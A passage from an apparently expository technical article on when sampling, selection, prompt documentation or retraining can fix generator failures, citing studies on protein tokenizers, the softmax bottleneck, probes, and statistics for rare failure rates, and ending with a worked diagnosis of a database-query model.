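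Researchers have measured this limit for proteins, which are chains of amino acids, or residues, that fold into three-dimensional shapes. The usual measure of similarity between a predicted and a true shape is the TM-score:

TM = (1/L) × Σ 1 / (1 + (d_i/d₀)²)

L is the number of residues in the true structure, and d_i is the distance between the two positions of residue i when the structures are aligned to give the highest score. The scale d₀ grows with L and is about 3.7 ångströms for a protein of 100 residues. A perfectly placed residue contributes 1 to the sum, and one off by d₀ contributes 0.5. Two identical structures score 1, and researchers usually take a score above 0.5 to mean that the overall fold is correct.

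*Adaptive Protein Tokenization* (2026) describes a tokenizer that can use different numbers of tokens for a protein. With 64 tokens, 99.4% of the reconstructed proteins scored above 0.5. If 0.5 is the threshold for an acceptable output, the other 0.6% are rare failures that come from the encoding. Selecting among a language model's outputs is unlikely to fix those failures at that token budget.

Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) compared eight tokenizers in *Benchmarking Protein Structure Tokenizers as Generation Targets for Language Models*. They trained the same 9-billion-parameter language model with each tokenizer, using the same data and amount of computation. The model received a protein's amino-acid sequence and features from ESM2-3B, a model trained on protein sequences, and generated one structure token per residue by greedy decoding.

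They also encoded each true structure and decoded it again, without the language model. For six of the tokenizers, this reconstruction scored above 0.95 on average. For the other two, AminoAseed and VanillaVQ, it scored only 0.48 and 0.42, so even a model that wrote exactly the tokens of the true structure would usually produce the wrong fold. (The reconstruction score is not a strict maximum, since some other token sequence might decode to a slightly better structure.)

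With these two tokenizers, the trained model scored 0.395 and 0.378, the lowest of the eight. Yet these scores covered 71% and 81% of the gap between the random-token score and the reconstruction score, the highest shares in the study. Similarly, a selector can recover most of an oracle gap and still return a bad output, since even the best available candidate may be bad.

### Dividing up the error in a protein generator

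The best tokenizer, DPLM-2, had a reconstruction score of 0.952, but the model trained with it scored 0.662 on 333 test proteins. ESMFold, a specialised model that predicts coordinates directly from the same ESM2 features, scored 0.870. Liu and colleagues tried to explain the 0.209 gap between the two models.

They sampled 32 structures per protein at temperature 1 to see how much improved decoding could contribute. The table adds the measured gains to the greedy score.

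| Output | Average TM-score |
|---|---|
| Random tokens | 0.177 |
| Greedy decoding | 0.662 |
| Medoid of 32 samples | 0.672 |
| Best of 32 samples, chosen by an oracle | 0.714 |
| ESMFold | 0.870 |
| True structure, encoded and decoded | 0.952 |

The oracle, which compared each sample with the true structure, gained 0.0515 over greedy decoding and did better on 84.4% of the proteins. The medoid, the sample most similar to the others, gained 0.0095 (95% confidence interval 0.0036 to 0.0157), or 18% of the oracle's gain. Unlike the oracle, the medoid can be used in deployment, because selecting it doesn't require the true structure. The study did not test likelihood ranking.

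Oracle selection therefore closed about a quarter of the gap to ESMFold, and the medoid closed about 5% with 32 times the generation compute. These figures come from a side experiment with one tokenizer. Elsewhere in the paper, Liu and colleagues describe best-of-N as outside the study's scope.

They attribute the largest part of the gap to long-range contacts, pairs of residues far apart in the chain but close together in the folded protein. ESM2's built-in contact predictor had a precision of 0.813 on these contacts, compared with 0.633 for the structures written by the language model. Across proteins, TM-score was about 0.05 higher for each 0.1 increase in this precision. If the relationship is causal, raising the precision from 0.633 to 0.813 would add about 0.091 to the TM-score, or 44% of the gap.

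They attribute about 0.07, or 33% of the gap, to discretisation, the use of a limited set of codes for a continuous shape. The evidence for this part is weaker. They extended the same trend line to the contact precision of reconstructed true structures, 0.983, and obtained a TM-score of 0.840, only 0.03 below ESMFold, which would be 14% of the gap. The estimate also extrapolates far beyond the data, and DPLM-2's tokens can express structures that score 0.952. The remaining shortfall may come from the model choosing the wrong tokens.

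Liu and colleagues point out that the two parts also overlap with the 5% for decoding, so the percentages can't be added. They conclude that the representation is "not the constraint" for DPLM-2, because its reconstruction score is well above ESMFold's. Most of the loss occurs between the input features and the tokens the model generates.

Selection gained little partly because the errors are spread along the whole chain. Replacing a random 10% of the model's tokens with the correct ones moved the score only 5% of the way to the reconstruction score, and replacing 40% moved it 28% of the way. A much better sample therefore has to differ from the greedy output in many places.

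A structure can be roughly correct even when many of its tokens are wrong. About 92% of DPLM-2's tokens differed from those of the true structure, yet its average score was above the threshold for a correct fold. Each token is a 13-bit code, and codes that differ by one bit tend to represent similar shapes. Changing one bit at 30% of positions lowered the reconstruction score by 0.019, while putting random codes at the same number of positions lowered it by 0.347. This kind of tokenizer makes good outputs more common because small token errors do less damage to the structure.

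### Tokens that can never rank first

The final layer of a language model stores a weight vector for each token. A token's logit is the dot product of its weight vector and the hidden state, sometimes plus a constant called a bias. A vocabulary may contain 50,000 tokens while the hidden state has only a few thousand dimensions, so the logits can't all vary independently.

*Sigsoftmax* (2018) restates a theorem of Yang and colleagues about this limit, known as the softmax bottleneck. The theorem concerns the table of true log-probabilities, which has one row per context and one column per token. The table's rank, r, is its number of linearly independent rows. If the hidden state has fewer than r − 1 dimensions, no setting of the weights can reproduce all the true probabilities exactly.

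A model can have tokens that are never the most probable. Suppose the hidden state has two dimensions, h₁ and h₂, and four tokens have the weight vectors (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, −1) and (0, 0). Their logits are h₁, h₂, −h₁ − h₂ and 0. The first three always sum to 0, so at least one of them is 0 or higher, and the fourth token can tie for the highest logit but never have it alone. Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, call such a token unargmaxable. Without biases, this happens whenever a token's weight vector lies inside the convex hull of the other tokens' vectors.

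Sampling can choose an unargmaxable token, although greedy decoding never does. The fourth token in the example can have a probability of up to 25%, so an oracle could find a correct output that contains it. Likelihood ranking could also find one, because a complete output with this token can still be the most likely output.

Grivas and colleagues developed an exact test for whether any hidden state gives a particular token a higher logit than every other token. Each comparison is a linear inequality, so linear programming can find such a state or prove that none exists. They first run a faster approximate search, which finds such a state for most tokens.

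Grivas and colleagues looked for unargmaxable tokens, which can never be a model's most likely prediction. They found none in seven language models, including BERT and GPT-2, but found some in 13 of 143 translation models. All 13 came from one collection of 32 models. Most of the affected tokens were single characters or corrupted text. Only two were word stems, and the model could spell both with other tokens, so they expected little effect on translation quality. The models they tested date from 2022 or earlier, but the problem should be no more common in newer models with more dimensions. In random final layers with 10,000 tokens, they expected no unargmaxable tokens beyond about 30 dimensions.

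*Lost in Backpropagation* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) proves that two dimensions are enough in principle to give the correct top token any probability below 1, whatever the vocabulary size. For example, if the tokens' weight vectors are evenly spaced around a circle, a hidden state pointing towards one token's vector ranks that token first. The proof does not show that training finds such an arrangement.

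Training adjusts a model by sending an error signal, the gradient, backwards from the logits through the earlier layers. The final layer compresses this signal from one number per vocabulary token to one number per hidden dimension. In five families of models, including Llama 3 and Qwen3, the part this layer blocked had 95% to 99% of the signal's length. The blocked and surviving parts are at right angles, so their lengths don't add up to the length of the whole, and the surviving part still had roughly 10% to 30% of the original length.

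To test the effect on learning, Godey and Artzi invented a trivial language in which each sequence repeats one randomly chosen symbol. A model with 576 hidden dimensions learned it easily with 1,024 symbols, but with 131,072 symbols it did not learn properly at any learning rate they tried. Both cases used the same amount of training text, so each symbol appeared about 40,000 times with the small vocabulary and only about 300 times with the large one. Some of the difficulty may come from having fewer examples of each symbol.

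A second experiment avoids this problem by comparing eight models with about 2 billion parameters each, which differed only in how narrow the final layer was. The model with the widest layer needed one sixteenth as much training text to match the final loss of the narrowest. The more likely danger for selection is therefore that poor training leaves some correct tokens with very little probability, rather than that the final layer can't rank them first.

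### Information that the output does not use

A model can fail even when its input contains the information it needs. In the protein study, ESM2's contact predictor recovered long-range contacts from the generator's input features more accurately than the generator did in its structures. This comparison doesn't show whether the generator's hidden states kept the contact information.

Researchers often look for unused information with a probe, a small model trained to predict some property from another model's hidden states. If a probe can distinguish two inputs by their hidden states, the states differ, so the 1/m limit for identical states doesn't apply. Retraining the later layers might then be enough to correct the failure.

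*Listen to the Latents* (Hsu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared the hidden states of a speech recogniser with those of the text-only language model it was built from. Both models received the same partial transcript, but only the recogniser received the audio. At each layer, the researchers measured how closely the two hidden states agreed in direction (their cosine similarity) and the ratio of their lengths. In the middle layers, both measures tended to be higher for tokens in names, especially the later tokens of words split into several pieces.

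Their decoder uses these measurements to decide when to consult the original language model:

1. It decodes greedily and calculates the two measures for each token.
2. If the values for a later piece of a word are typical of names, it goes back to the start of the word and switches to beam search.
3. For the selected tokens, it adds a weighted share of the language model's log-probability to the recogniser's own.
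4. Once the beams agree on an ordinary word, it picks the best one and returns to greedy decoding.

Hsu and colleagues report that this recognised names better than either beam search or applying the language model everywhere, with about the same overall word error rate as beam search. It needed about 1.4 times the computation of greedy decoding, while beam search needed 5 times.

The hidden states showed which tokens might benefit from correction, but the corrections came from the language model's probabilities, so the result is weak evidence that the recogniser's states already contained the right name. Hsu and colleagues also cite earlier work that separated correct from incorrect reasoning by how hidden states change from layer to layer. A selector could use such a signal where likelihood fails, but it may not work everywhere. Novosad's small network, trained on a speech recogniser's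 internal features, gave no significant gain when choosing among 16 transcripts.

### Supplying missing knowledge

If a model lacks a fact, putting the fact in the prompt can raise q without changing the weights. *NovelAPIBench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with programming tasks that require new or changed library functions (APIs). Its main experiments used Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on 1,670 tasks covering 856 APIs.

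They kept a task only if the model failed it in all three samples at temperature 0.8 and a stronger model could solve it with documentation. Three failures are weak evidence about a single task, since the model would fail a task with q = 0.5 three times in a row 12.5% of the time. But on the 348 tasks set aside for testing, the model solved only one (0.3%) with greedy decoding and no documentation. With full documentation for the relevant API, it solved 71.3%.

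The kind of documentation mattered greatly. Across all 1,670 tasks, the success rate was 67.2% with usage examples alone, 50.0% with source code, 43.0% with the API's name and parameters, and 3.2% with a description of how it works. The full documentation gave 71.4%. Without documentation, the most common mistake was choosing the wrong API or inventing one, and giving the name alone reduced such errors from 83.1% of tasks to 41.9%.

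The benchmark probably overstates how much the documentation helps. The tests require a program to call the target API, so a program that does the job another way counts as a failure. The researchers also used the examples when writing and filtering the tasks. Success rates were lower with newly written examples, but examples were still the most useful kind of documentation.

A deployed system first has to find the right documentation. When a search tool supplied the five best matches from a larger collection, success fell from 71.4% to 51.0%. Part of the drop remained even on tasks where the search found the target API, perhaps because the retrieved text was incomplete or included distracting material about other APIs.

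Fine-tuning on other APIs did not replace the missing knowledge. On the 348 held-out tasks, the two fine-tuned models solved at most 2.3% without documentation but 82.8% and 85.3% with it. Liu and colleagues conclude that training can improve how a model uses documentation, but that the prompt is a better place for the details that change.

### New candidates from criticism

A checker can also add information to the prompt by explaining what is wrong with a candidate. In the example where 20 inputs share one state, 16 independent draws fail 44% of the time under an oracle. If the generator never repeats a rejected answer, 16 guesses cover 16 of the 20 possibilities, and the failure rate drops to 20%. If each criticism instead rules out half of the remaining possibilities, five criticisms are enough to identify the answer. Such criticism requires a checker that can distinguish the original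 inputs.

Tomihari and Ichikawa (2026), in *LLM-as-an-Improver*, use criticism to extend a pool of candidates. Their method works as follows:

1. A language model checks each candidate against criteria drawn from the problem, records possible faults and chooses a winner.
2. If every candidate scores poorly or too many judgments remain uncertain, the model writes three more: a repaired version of the winner, a repaired version of the runner-up and a solution based on a new approach.
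3. The system discards duplicates and invalid answers. New programs must also compile and pass the public tests.
4. The model compares the remaining new candidates with the original winner and selects one.

They tested two models on eight benchmarks, using the same model for generation, checking and repair. The method was more accurate than selection from the original pool in nine of the 16 model-benchmark combinations, equally accurate in four and less accurate in three. The largest gain was from 53.03% to 57.07%, for Qwen3-32B on the science benchmark GPQA Diamond. On the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, the method solved some problems for which every original candidate was wrong.

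Those solved problems show that adding candidates can overcome the limit of a fixed pool. How much the criticism contributed is unclear, because the original pools had only three or five candidates and the selector used for comparison received no new ones. A few more ordinary draws might have solved some of the same problems. A checker that is the same model as the generator may also lack the same knowledge.

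### Changing the generator

Further training helps only if it changes the part of the system that causes the failure. Training the layers after a shared hidden state can't overcome the 1/m limit, and training a language model won't let it generate protein shapes that its tokenizer's codes can't represent.

Training a model on its own selected samples, as Asaria and colleagues did with speech, also requires the model to produce some good samples. Reinforcement learning has the same difficulty. A common version draws several answers to each question and learns from the differences between their rewards, so it learns nothing from a question if every answer fails. With q = 0.01 and five answers per question, all five fail 95% of the time.

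In *Where RL Breaks*, Wang and Chen (2026) used failures to choose new training text. They looked for short phrases that often appeared in wrong answers after reinforcement learning. For the small model OLMo2-1B on school mathematics problems, these included "Let's recheck". Answers containing one of these phrases were right 24% of the time, compared with 44% for the rest. For stronger models, the phrases more often named a specific operation, such as finding the inverse of a matrix.

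They then gathered 35 million tokens of text containing these phrases from existing training collections, continued training the base model on it, and repeated the reinforcement learning. In 10 of 11 settings, this gave higher accuracy than the same procedure with text found by searching for neutral phrases such as "step 1". On the school mathematics problems, the advantage was 2.0 points when the extra training came before the model's final stage of pretraining. Most of the results come from single runs, and accuracy varied by about one point between repeated runs, so the smaller gains are uncertain.

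Accuracy on answers containing the failure phrases also rose, sometimes sharply. Before the extra training, Qwen3-4B used the phrase "the inverse of A" in 56 answers in one setting, all of them wrong. Afterwards it used the phrase in 2,219 answers, and 49.9% were right. The model evidently used the phrase much more widely after training, perhaps on easier questions, so the two figures don't measure improvement on the same problems.

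Wang and Chen also found that for nearly half of the questions with a wrong answer, the original model answered correctly in another sample. An oracle could have repaired those failures without any training. For the rest, the few samples drawn contained no right answer to select.

A system can also change its generator while it is running. *Test-Time Noise Guided Adaptation for Realistic Autoregressive Video Generation* (Karageorgiou, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) addresses videos that reach a point from which the model can't continue realistically, even though each frame so far looks plausible. The video model works by predicting and removing random noise. Before accepting new frames, the system looks one step ahead and checks whether the predicted noise has the statistical properties of real random noise. If it doesn't, the system adjusts a copy of the model's weights until the new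 frames lead to a better prediction, with a penalty for moving too far from the original frames. On 15-second videos, the paper reports an average reduction of 28.3% in Fréchet Video Distance, a measure of how much generated videos differ from real ones.

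## How can one test whether a failure can be sampled away?

More samples, a better selector, documentation in the prompt and further training each repair different failures. One experiment on a frozen generator can usually narrow down which of them is worth trying. For each test input, an engineer would:

1. Run greedy decoding once and record the output's log-probability.
2. Draw N candidates with the prompt and settings planned for deployment, using fresh random numbers each time, and record their log-probabilities.
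3. Judge the greedy output and all N candidates with the oracle. A hindsight oracle is good enough for a test.
4. Compare the greedy output, a random candidate, the most likely candidate and the oracle's choice.

The last three come from the same pool, so only selection can explain a difference between them. The greedy output stays out of the pool during the test, although a deployed system can add it. For the random candidate, averaging the failure rate over the whole pool gives a less noisy estimate than picking one output. If that average is well above the greedy failure rate, greedy decoding already removes many stray failures in one pass.

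The other three choices are more informative input by input.

| Greedy | Most likely candidate | Oracle's choice | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | right | nothing to repair |
| wrong | right | right | search error |
| wrong | wrong | right | wrong mode, or at least a weak selector |
| right | wrong | right | likelihood ranking does harm |
| right | wrong | wrong | sampling is worse than greedy decoding |
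| wrong | wrong | wrong | no good candidate in the pool |

In the second row, the search error is certain only if the selected candidate has a higher total log-probability than the greedy output. Otherwise the pool may have missed a bad mode. In the third row, a wrong candidate outranked a good one, so likelihood is a weak selector for that input whether or not the wrong candidate is the mode. By the earlier sampling check, the mode is probably wrong if the wrong candidate's probability is at least 3/N. For short outputs, the certificate based on a single greedy run can sometimes settle whether it is. A reward model or voting rule can have its own column, and it is a weak selector wherever it fails and the oracle succeeds.

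The last row is the hardest to interpret, because a good candidate may be rare or practically impossible.

### Three checks on inputs without a good candidate

The quickest check needs a known good answer y*. The engineer feeds it to the model token by token and multiplies the probabilities. Since y* is only one of the acceptable outputs,

q(x) ≥ p(y*|x), so the expected number of draws until a success, 1/q(x), is at most 1/p(y*|x)

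If the model gives a known correct answer a probability of 0.01, the first correct draw takes at most 100 tries on average. The calculation must use the same temperature and token cutoffs as the sampler. If several correct answers are known, adding their probabilities gives a tighter bound.

A tiny p(y*|x) doesn't show that q is tiny, because the known answer may be one of many good ones. Even short answers can be worded in different ways. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) had three language models answer each of about 1,700 factual questions 1,000 times. The exact reference answer never appeared for 64% of questions, but all the answers were wrong for only 56%, so the models sometimes gave the right answer only in other words.

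A second check is to count successes per input. *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking tasks, reports these counts for eight attempts at each of 25 tasks. In one setting, the model listed as Opus solved six tasks on every attempt and never solved eight others. Gemini solved no task on every attempt, but there were only six it never solved. Opus was more consistent, but a perfect selector would have solved 19 tasks with Gemini's attempts and only 17 with Opus's.

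Eight failed attempts are too few to call a task impossible. A task with a success probability of q = 0.31 per attempt fails eight times in a row about 5% of the time. *Evaluating Neural Decompilation of Dart AOT Binaries* (2026) describes how tasks with low success probabilities enter and leave the solved set between random seeds while the total number solved changes comparatively little. At q = 0.05, for example, a batch of eight contains a success 34% of the time, and only one of two batches contains a success 45% of the time. The count should come from fresh draws, because an input reaches this stage only by failing in the first pool.

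No number of failures proves that q = 0, and neither does a coverage curve that has stopped rising. An engineer can instead choose a success rate too small to be useful, such as 1%, and stop after 299 draws without a success, which is enough to rule out a higher rate with 95% confidence. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) analyses this rule and calculates that an input with a true rate of 0.5% would be classed as a practical zero 22% of the time. That classification is correct because 0.5% is below the chosen limit, but 1,000 draws on the same input would almost always find a success. A forecast from fewer draws needs a separate test, and *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) checked its forecasts against 10,000 withheld samples per problem.

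The third check is whether the hidden states contain the missing information. Gekhman and colleagues trained a linear classifier on other questions to predict from the hidden state whether an answer to a question was correct. They then added the reference answer to each pool of sampled answers that lacked it. On 9% of questions, the classifier ranked the reference above every wrong answer even though the model had never produced a correct one in 1,000 draws. Using the classifier to choose from the original pools improved accuracy over greedy decoding by a relative 12%. A further 40% improvement would have been possible if the pools had contained the right answers.

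For those questions, the model could recognise an answer that it practically never generated. But the classifier was given the answer along with the question, so the result doesn't show that the answer can be read from the question's hidden state alone. The size of the pool also matters, because random ranking would put the right answer ahead of ten wrong ones one time in eleven. When a probe finds nothing, the information may still be present in a form that a linear classifier can't read.

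*On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) uses a simpler test that needs no access to hidden states. It supplies the first token of the right answer and lets the model write the rest. Any hint narrows the possibilities, so the test also supplies wrong first tokens that are about as probable and belong to the same type of answer. If only the right first token leads to the right answer, the model probably fails at choosing that token. The paper cites a 2026 study by Calderon and colleagues, which found that frontier models are limited by recall rather than missing knowledge.

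### How many inputs does a rare failure need?

Suppose a system fails independently on a share r of inputs. It gets through n inputs without a failure with probability (1 − r)^n. Setting this to 0.05 gives the largest failure rate that is compatible with a clean test at 95% confidence:

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation, known as the rule of three, holds because −ln 0.05 is very close to 3. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) credits a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand with the classic warning that observing no events doesn't mean there is no risk. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same calculation to safety tests. No failures in 520 trials is consistent with a failure rate of up to 0.57%, and none in 2,100 with a rate of up to 0.14%.

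A test with no failures is also poor evidence for choosing between two very low failure rates. In 520 trials, a system that fails 0.1% of the time has a 0.59 probability of producing no failures, and one that fails 0.05% of the time has a 0.77 probability.

Comparing two systems takes many more inputs. If each runs on its own random set, the usual approximation for the size of each set is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [r₁(1 − r₁) + r₂(1 − r₂)] / (r₁ − r₂)²

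The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Distinguishing a failure rate of 1% from one of 0.5% takes about 4,700 inputs per system, or 9,400 in total.

Running both systems on the same inputs usually requires fewer inputs, because those on which they agree don't contribute to the difference between them. The expression in square brackets then becomes approximately the share of inputs on which exactly one system fails. If the better system fixes half of the other's failures and adds none, that share is 0.5% and about 1,600 inputs are enough. If it fixes failures on 0.75% of inputs but adds failures on 0.25%, about 3,100 are needed. If the two systems' failures are unrelated, the number is 4,700 again, though both systems now share one set of inputs. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends paired comparisons because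 language models tend to do badly on the same questions.

The standard test for such pairs is McNemar's, which checks for a more uneven split in the disagreements than coin tosses would produce. Six disagreements that all favour one system give p = 0.03, while five give p = 0.06. The *evalci* software library for evaluation statistics (Chandrahas, 2026) uses the exact form of the test below 25 disagreements. Testing whether the oracle beats likelihood ranking on the same pool is pointless, since the oracle can't fail where likelihood ranking succeeds. The useful results are the size of the gap between them and its confidence interval.

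Repeated draws don't count as extra inputs. If 100 inputs each succeed on 100 draws, the rule of three for inputs uses n = 100, so up to 3% of inputs in deployment could still fail on every draw. With m draws per input and a correlation ρ between the results for one input, the variance of the average is larger than for independent results by the factor

1 + (m − 1)ρ

In *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), a comparison of ways to give models feedback on code, this factor ranged from 2.4 to 12.4 with 13 repeats per task. The 13 repeats therefore gave as much information as about five independent tasks at best and barely more than one at worst. Miller calculates that if success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, four draws per question halve the variance of the average score, and even unlimited draws reduce it by only two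 thirds. To get a valid interval, Chandrahas resamples whole inputs together with all their draws.

### A tree search that worked by sampling

*From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows why the comparison must hold the prompt fixed. Each of its 183 test tasks requires a model to combine disaster-response tools, such as flood mapping and damage assessment, into a workflow. With 32 attempts per task, ordinary sampling from GPT-4o-mini found a correct workflow on 139 tasks. A tree search using about the same number of tokens found one on 153.

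The tree search also used a different prompt, and in the configuration tested, no attempt at a complete workflow depended on earlier ones. When the researchers sampled independently with the tree search's prompt, they found correct workflows on 154 tasks. That was 15 more than ordinary sampling (p = 0.0015) and one more than the tree search (p = 1.000). With the newer Qwen3.5-9B, the same control found correct workflows on 160 tasks, and two runs of the tree search found them on 162 and 157. The gain on GPT-4o-mini evidently came from the prompt, which had raised q on some tasks. Because this configuration wasn't adaptive, Chen and colleagues don't conclude that adaptive tree search is useless.

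Only about half of the improvement in the pool reached the final answers. The system returned the most frequent workflow, which was correct on 121 tasks with ordinary sampling and 129 with the tree's prompt, a gain of 8 tasks that could be due to chance (p = 0.17). In 57 of 60 cases where a wrong workflow outvoted a correct one, the winner contained real planning errors, so an overly strict oracle doesn't explain the gap. A language model that checked the leading candidates against the tool specifications corrected 90 wrong votes across nine pools but overturned 175 correct ones.

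The audit also found that sending the same random seed with every request can accidentally undermine the protocol. With the shared seed, 32 attempts produced an average of only 2.03 distinct responses per task, compared with 3.96 without it. Coverage was 133 tasks with the seed and 139 without it, a difference that was not significant. An engineer should therefore count distinct outputs before treating a pool as N independent draws.

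### Checking whether robot candidates differ

A robot's outcome depends on both the action it chooses and luck afterward, which makes an oracle look better than it is. Suppose eight actions each succeed half the time. If each runs once, at least one succeeds 99.6% of the time, but repeating that action would succeed only half the time.

In *When Does Test-Time Search Help World Action Models?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested Cosmos Policy, a robot policy that predicts the value of its own actions. They set their decision rules before seeing the selection data, and they checked whether the candidates led to different outcomes before crediting any gain. From each of 263 saved simulator states, they ran each of eight candidate action sequences twice, with the same policy finishing the task each time. In 82% of the states, all 16 runs had the same outcome, which left little for a selector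 to improve. The candidates' movements varied at least as much in those states as in the others, so the candidates weren't near copies.

Choosing by the policy's predicted value did 1.66 percentage points worse than choosing at random (95% interval −2.49 to −0.71). An oracle that chose and scored candidates on the same runs appeared to gain 7.1 points. When one repeat determined the choice and the other scored it, the gain shrank to 1.40 points. Resampling individual states gave an interval of 0.31 to 2.60, but resampling whole episodes gave −0.25 to 3.40. States from the same episode are related, so the wider interval is safer. It includes zero, so it remains unclear whether a perfect selector could have helped.

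Two repeats per candidate were too few to show whether some candidates were reliably better than others. In 20 states, one candidate succeeded both times while another failed both times, but randomly shuffling the results among candidates would produce about 15 such states. Before a separate experiment on saving computation, Liu and colleagues ran a small trial to estimate how wide the confidence interval would be. It would have been too wide to answer the question, so they didn't run the full experiment and reported the question as open.

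A simulator fault also silently corrupted camera images in 0.67% of episodes in ordinary runs, but in up to 65% in a planning mode that used much more computation. Without a check on the images, such a fault could make extra computation look harmful.

### A worked diagnosis

An engineer could test a model that turns written requests into short database queries by drawing 16 queries for each of 2,000 independent requests. A hindsight oracle would then compare each query's result with the correct one.

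| Choice | Failures | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Random candidate (average) | 110 | 5.5% |
| Greedy output | 60 | 3.0% |
| Most likely candidate | 50 | 2.5% |
| Oracle's choice | 22 | 1.1% |

Greedy decoding fails on 60 requests. On 14 of these, the most likely candidate is correct and more probable than the greedy query, so they are search errors. Likelihood ranking fails on 4 requests that greedy decoding gets right. A split of 14 to 4 gives p = 0.03 in McNemar's test, so the improvement is probably real, but beam search might achieve it with less computation.

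On another 24 requests, the pool contains a correct query but the most likely one is wrong. In 20 of these, the wrong query has a probability of at least 0.2, and 16 draws would miss a more probable query less than 3% of the time. The mode is therefore almost certainly wrong for most of the 20, and more draws won't help likelihood ranking. The engineer tries a rough check, discarding queries that crash or return nothing. This repairs 9 of the 24 without causing new failures, which lowers the failure rate from 2.5% to 2.05%. Fixing the other 15 would require a better selector.

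The remaining 22 requests have no correct query in the pool. For 6 of them, the model gives the reference query a probability of at least 0.01, so a success should take at most 100 draws on average. The engineer draws 299 new candidates for each of the 22 requests. Correct queries appear for those 6 and for 2 more, where the model words the query differently from the reference. The other 14 get none. If all 14 had q = 0.01, we would expect fewer than one to fail on all 299 draws, so most must have a lower q.

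For 5 of the 14 requests, a probe trained on other requests ranks the reference query above at least 40 different wrong ones. The model seems to have the relevant information but not use it, so these requests are good candidates for further training. The probe finds no signal for the other 9, all of which concern a table added after the model's training. When the prompt includes a description of that table, the model answers 8 of the 9 correctly on the first draw.

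Sixteen draws could remove at most 38 of the 60 failures from greedy decoding, and the selectors available now remove a net 19. Removing another 8 would take up to a few hundred draws and a reliable checker. For the last 14, which are 0.7% of requests (95% interval about 0.4% to 1.2%), the engineer should stop sampling and change the prompt or the model.
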